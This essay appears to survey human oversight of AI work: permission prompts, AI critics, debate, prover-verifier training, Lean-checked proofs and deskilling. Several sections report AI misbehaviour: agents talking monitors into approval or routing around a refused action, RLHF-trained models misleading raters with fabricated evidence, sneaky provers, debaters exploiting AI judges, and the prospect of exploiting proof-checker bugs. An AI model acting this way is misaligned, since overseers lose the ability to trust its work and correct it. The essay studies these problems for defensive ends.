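An agent may not reliably list its own assumptions, since it can make one without recording it. The researchers in the Microsoft studies wrote the lists by hand, so the results do not show how well software would write them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find important choices that an agent did not point out to the user, along with the evidence a person would need to check them.

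Links should lead to the source, such as the live basket or the ticket page, rather than to the agent's description of it. A tick should mean that something other than the agent's account supports the claim. Anthropic's experience with its automated check supports this. The check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, partly so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. When the developers also let it read the explanations and the results of earlier actions, it did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. That is a small sample, and people may respond differently from software, but an agent could talk either into approving something.

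A test result would be more useful with a note of what the tests left out. "All tests passed; none included a refund" would have pointed people to the silent defect. In specialist work, someone who knows the subject has to choose the cues. The biologist chose to plot the alternating legs, which an engineer who had never watched a fly walk would probably not have thought to do.

Permission requests should be few enough for people to read, and they should concern actions that are serious or hard to undo. Each should show what the action will affect, whether the person can reverse it and which details the agent inferred. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, also recommend distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. Otherwise the agent may look for another way to do what the person has just rejected. They warn against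 treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may have approved only because they were tired.

Designers should test such a display by measuring how many errors people catch and how long they spend, because people in the third Microsoft study grew more confident without catching more errors. Review time can differ greatly between agents that look equally good. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

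## Can people oversee work they could not check by themselves?

A hospital pharmacist who can't read code has to approve an AI-written program that calculates drug doses for children. Logs, explanations and the full source code would add little to what she knows, because she could not tell a correct line from a faulty one. A programmer with only two minutes for a review that takes two hours would not be much better off.

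AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising work that people could not check by themselves. Some at Google DeepMind prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also refer to checking many outputs. Most proposals use AI to turn the work into something the overseer can check.

### When checking is easier than producing

A route through a maze is hard to find but easy to check once it is drawn. If someone claims that the maze has no route, there is nothing to trace, so a checker has to try every path.

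Flaws in a piece of work are similar. If someone tells the pharmacist that the program treats kilograms as pounds, she can check without knowing how to program, by entering a child of 20 kg and seeing whether the dose suits a child of about 9 kg. To confirm a claim that the program has no flaws, she would have to test every combination of drug, age, weight and kidney function.

Long arguments are also easier to refute than to approve. Suppose one step in a 200-step argument is wrong. A reader who checks ten steps at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it, but if someone points out the faulty step, she only has to check that one. Pointing out the step doesn't help when she lacks the knowledge to judge it, or when the work has no separate steps, as with a judgment that a treatment plan is wise.

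### AI critics

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's work, so it can show an overseer where to look. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test at OpenAI in which critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than paid human reviewers did, but also reported some bugs that did not exist. People working with critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer false ones, so the people helped mainly by discarding false alarms. The pharmacist could judge whether the weight error was real, but not whether a supposed error in how the program manages memory was.

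In a Google DeepMind experiment, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) asked people whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI checker judged the same sentences by searching the web, selecting quotations and reasoning about each claim, then gave a verdict with a confidence score. The checker was right on 87.7 percent of sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people and 80.6 percent for a majority vote of several people.

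The checker was much less accurate when it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the checker's on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3 percent.

The researchers then gave different groups different parts of the checker's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the checker's verdict was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, about the same as the 61.5 percent without help. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were 86 percent accurate when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, because they tended to follow the verdict rather than judge the quotations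 for themselves.

The combined accuracy reached 91.3 percent with majority votes from people who had seen the quotations. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because these votes came from a later round open to people who had already taken part. In a third round, people without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3 percent. By then the quotations made no significant difference, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score made people less accurate.

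The arrangement also does not correct the checker's confident mistakes. From the reported figures, the checker was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person reviewed, or about three-quarters of the errors that remained at 91.3 percent accuracy. Sending those sentences to the same people would not have helped, since their majority vote was right on only about 82 percent of them, compared with about 92 percent for the checker.

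*Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage in two studies from the kinds of assistance it tested. People were unlikely to know anything relevant to the questions that the model didn't already know. The DeepMind raters could at least search the web and evaluate sources. A person with no relevant knowledge and no way to look things up can add little to a model that is usually right.

### Debate between models

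In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge hears the best case for each answer and the other side's objections to it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, assuming that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If one debater's argument has 200 steps and one of them is wrong, the other debater only has to find that step.

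*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three turns of at most 100 words each.

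Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Another group questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one of the statements, whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

The rise is statistically significant, but it overstates how much debate helped. The debate group started below 50 percent, so people who guessed again would also have improved on average. The percentages come from 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group. The debate group's final accuracy has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 47 to 67 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. The final gap between the two groups is about nine percentage points, with an interval from about −6 to 24.

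Combining several people's judgments looks more promising. When Carro and colleagues took the majority vote of small groups who had read the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Confidence was also a useful signal of accuracy, unlike in many experiments with explanations. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74 percent of the time.

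A hospital could not safely save time by replacing the human judges with a weaker model. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent and a small open model did significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance.

Debate did not help in the DeepMind experiment either. People who saw two AI analyses arguing for opposite verdicts did not differ in accuracy from unaided people, whether the checker was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the analyses. Quotations without any argument worked significantly better.

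Earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review may explain part of this. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly. A debater may offer only rhetoric unless it can give the judge a new fact by quoting the hidden text. A debater would help the pharmacist most by producing a test case she could run.

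Even with better evidence, debate can fail when a false argument is so long and tangled that the honest debater knows its conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it leaves the judge with no specific step to check.

### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A critic or an opponent helps the overseer check finished work. Developers can also train the model to produce work that is easier to check, so that she can follow the steps herself. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) did this with school arithmetic problems.

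A small model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A stronger model, the prover, earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted. In its helpful role, those solutions had to be right, and in its sneaky role, they had to be wrong. The verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions, and the cycle repeated. A solution could therefore keep earning rewards only if its steps convinced a verifier that had trained on earlier sneaky solutions.

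The researchers also asked people to judge solutions under a time limit. As the provers were trained, people became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The improvement suggests that solutions that are clear to a small model can also be clear to a hurried person. But the same training also made the model better at fooling people, so a developer has to be sure which role the final model is playing.

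A model trained only to get the right answer can be right more often than one that also has to be easy to follow. That loss of accuracy may be worthwhile if reviewers catch a larger share of the errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model gets 90 percent of answers right and reviewers catch 30 percent of its errors, while a model that is easier to follow gets 85 percent right and reviewers catch 70 percent of its errors. In every 1,000 answers, reviewers would miss 70 errors from the first model and 45 from the second.

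The main limitation is that the training used problems with known answers. The paper expresses the hope that later methods will need few such problems or none. Until then, developers have to train on easy problems and hope the clear style carries over to problems nobody can grade, where they need it most.

### When training rewards approval

Companies often train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters can't tell right answers from wrong but convincing ones, the training may reward the model for being convincing. Training would then favor errors that are hard for the overseer to see.

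The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Thirty-five people judged a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer, and ten students judged its programs, with ten minutes for each. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly a quarter of an hour of reading, so the judges could not read them in full.

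Training raised people's approval of the model's answers without making the answers much more accurate. With one version of the training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

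In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The software that scored the answers was not given the passages at all. Because of these two faults, the model could only learn to sound right, not to answer correctly.

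When the researchers supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. They also accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The 2024 result therefore provides little evidence about ordinary training. It is still relevant to work that overseers can't check, because there too the rater can't tell what is true. The comparison is imperfect, since a capable model might have the right answer even when its rater does not. Neither study shows whether such a model would learn to report it.

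Later work still finds that training can reward the wrong thing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent, while empty rhetoric, evasive wording and unverified claims all became more common. The study measured misleading language, not how many people it misled. Wells and colleagues (2026, cited by Carro and colleagues) found that training models through debate improved their mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the AI judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced this exploitation compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback, so debate seems to lessen the problem but not eliminate it.

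*LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes a defence for people already dealing with a persuasive model. A second model reads the conversation and can send the person a private warning after each turn. It does not see the first model's private reasoning, so both the second model and the person could miss a lie that looks sound from the conversation alone.

### A proof that nobody has to follow

Mathematics offers a much stronger kind of help. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take a person more than 23 years of full-time work.

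*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof reduces everything to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step is simple enough for the kernel, a small program, to accept or reject. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), volunteers established within about a day that the proof was correct.

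People know that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone yet knows why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, an unfinished 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of AI, reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims and proves none of them outright. This is an excellent example for philosophers who think that evidence of reliability is enough.

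Lean's kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The Lean version is false because it uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a mistake that made a statement too easy to prove could pass every mechanical check.

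People had little to read for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a statement that experts had vetted. Volunteers put it in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Checking definitions can be a much larger job. An AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its version of the theorem means, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

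Sometimes the computer has checked a theorem other than the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume that its main result had been checked.

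People also have to trust the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spate of bugs that AI models helped to find in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Such a bug could make a checker accept a false proof, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI system do this unless someone asked it to. The volunteers ran the Riemann proof through several independent checkers, two of which come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the main theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms.

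Sometimes one person cannot even run the checks alone. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Why most work has no certificate

The pharmacist could ask for a similar proof about her dose program. A programmer might prove that it never recommends more than 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the pharmacist would not need to read the code. But a program that always recommended zero would also meet that limit. For a proof to show that the doses are good, she would have to state what a good dose is for every child, including those who have kidney disease or take other medicines, and much of that depends on medical evidence and judgment.

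No formal proof can show that 10 mg per kilogram is safe, because that is a fact about children's bodies. A proof also can't show that the nurse entered the right weight. Most oversight tasks depend on facts like these. Lean has no statement that means "this scan shows no bleed" or "this applicant will repay", and even if it did, nobody could prove it from axioms.

Partial certificates are still useful. If a proof rules out doses above a fixed limit, the pharmacist can spend her time checking doses below it. The statement of what the program must do is also much shorter than the program, and someone who knows medicine but not code can help write it.

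### Asking the author to explain

STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, now requires each submission for 2027 to include a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a 20- to 30-minute video on the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

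The rule tests whether the author understands the paper, not whether the paper is correct. It might suit other organisations that let staff submit AI-written work. The hospital could ask the person who commissioned the dose program to explain how it handles a premature baby, and a confused answer would be a good reason to wait. A recording is a weaker test than a conversation because listeners can't ask unexpected questions. People also tend to overrate how well they understand a mechanism, so a fluent talk is only modest evidence that the speaker understands the work.

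Listening also takes time. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If each video lasted 25 minutes, watching them all once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

### Losing the ability to check

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that when designers automate the routine work, they leave a person to deal with whatever the machine can't handle. That person needs more skill than before but gets less practice, because operators used to practice by doing the routine work.

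Recent evidence from medicine fits this. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may have changed too. But these doctors were experienced, and the fall appeared within months.

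In the DeepMind experiment, people who checked facts without help were right on 75.1 percent of sentences in the first round and 82.7 percent in the third, after more practice. If a company used the combined arrangement every day, people would see only the 15 percent of sentences that are hardest for the AI. They would lose most of their practice on ordinary sentences, and with it some of their sense of what an accurate sentence looks like.

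An organisation can keep some of the practice by having people do a random share of cases unaided. The pharmacist might calculate one dose in twenty by hand before she looks at the program's answer. This takes time that the hospital bought the program to save, so managers will be tempted to drop it, especially after a long run without errors.

New staff need more practice than that. An experienced pharmacist who notices that a dose looks too high for a small child draws on thousands of doses she worked out herself. A trainee who starts after the program arrives hasn't yet built that skill, and working out one dose in twenty may not be enough to build it.
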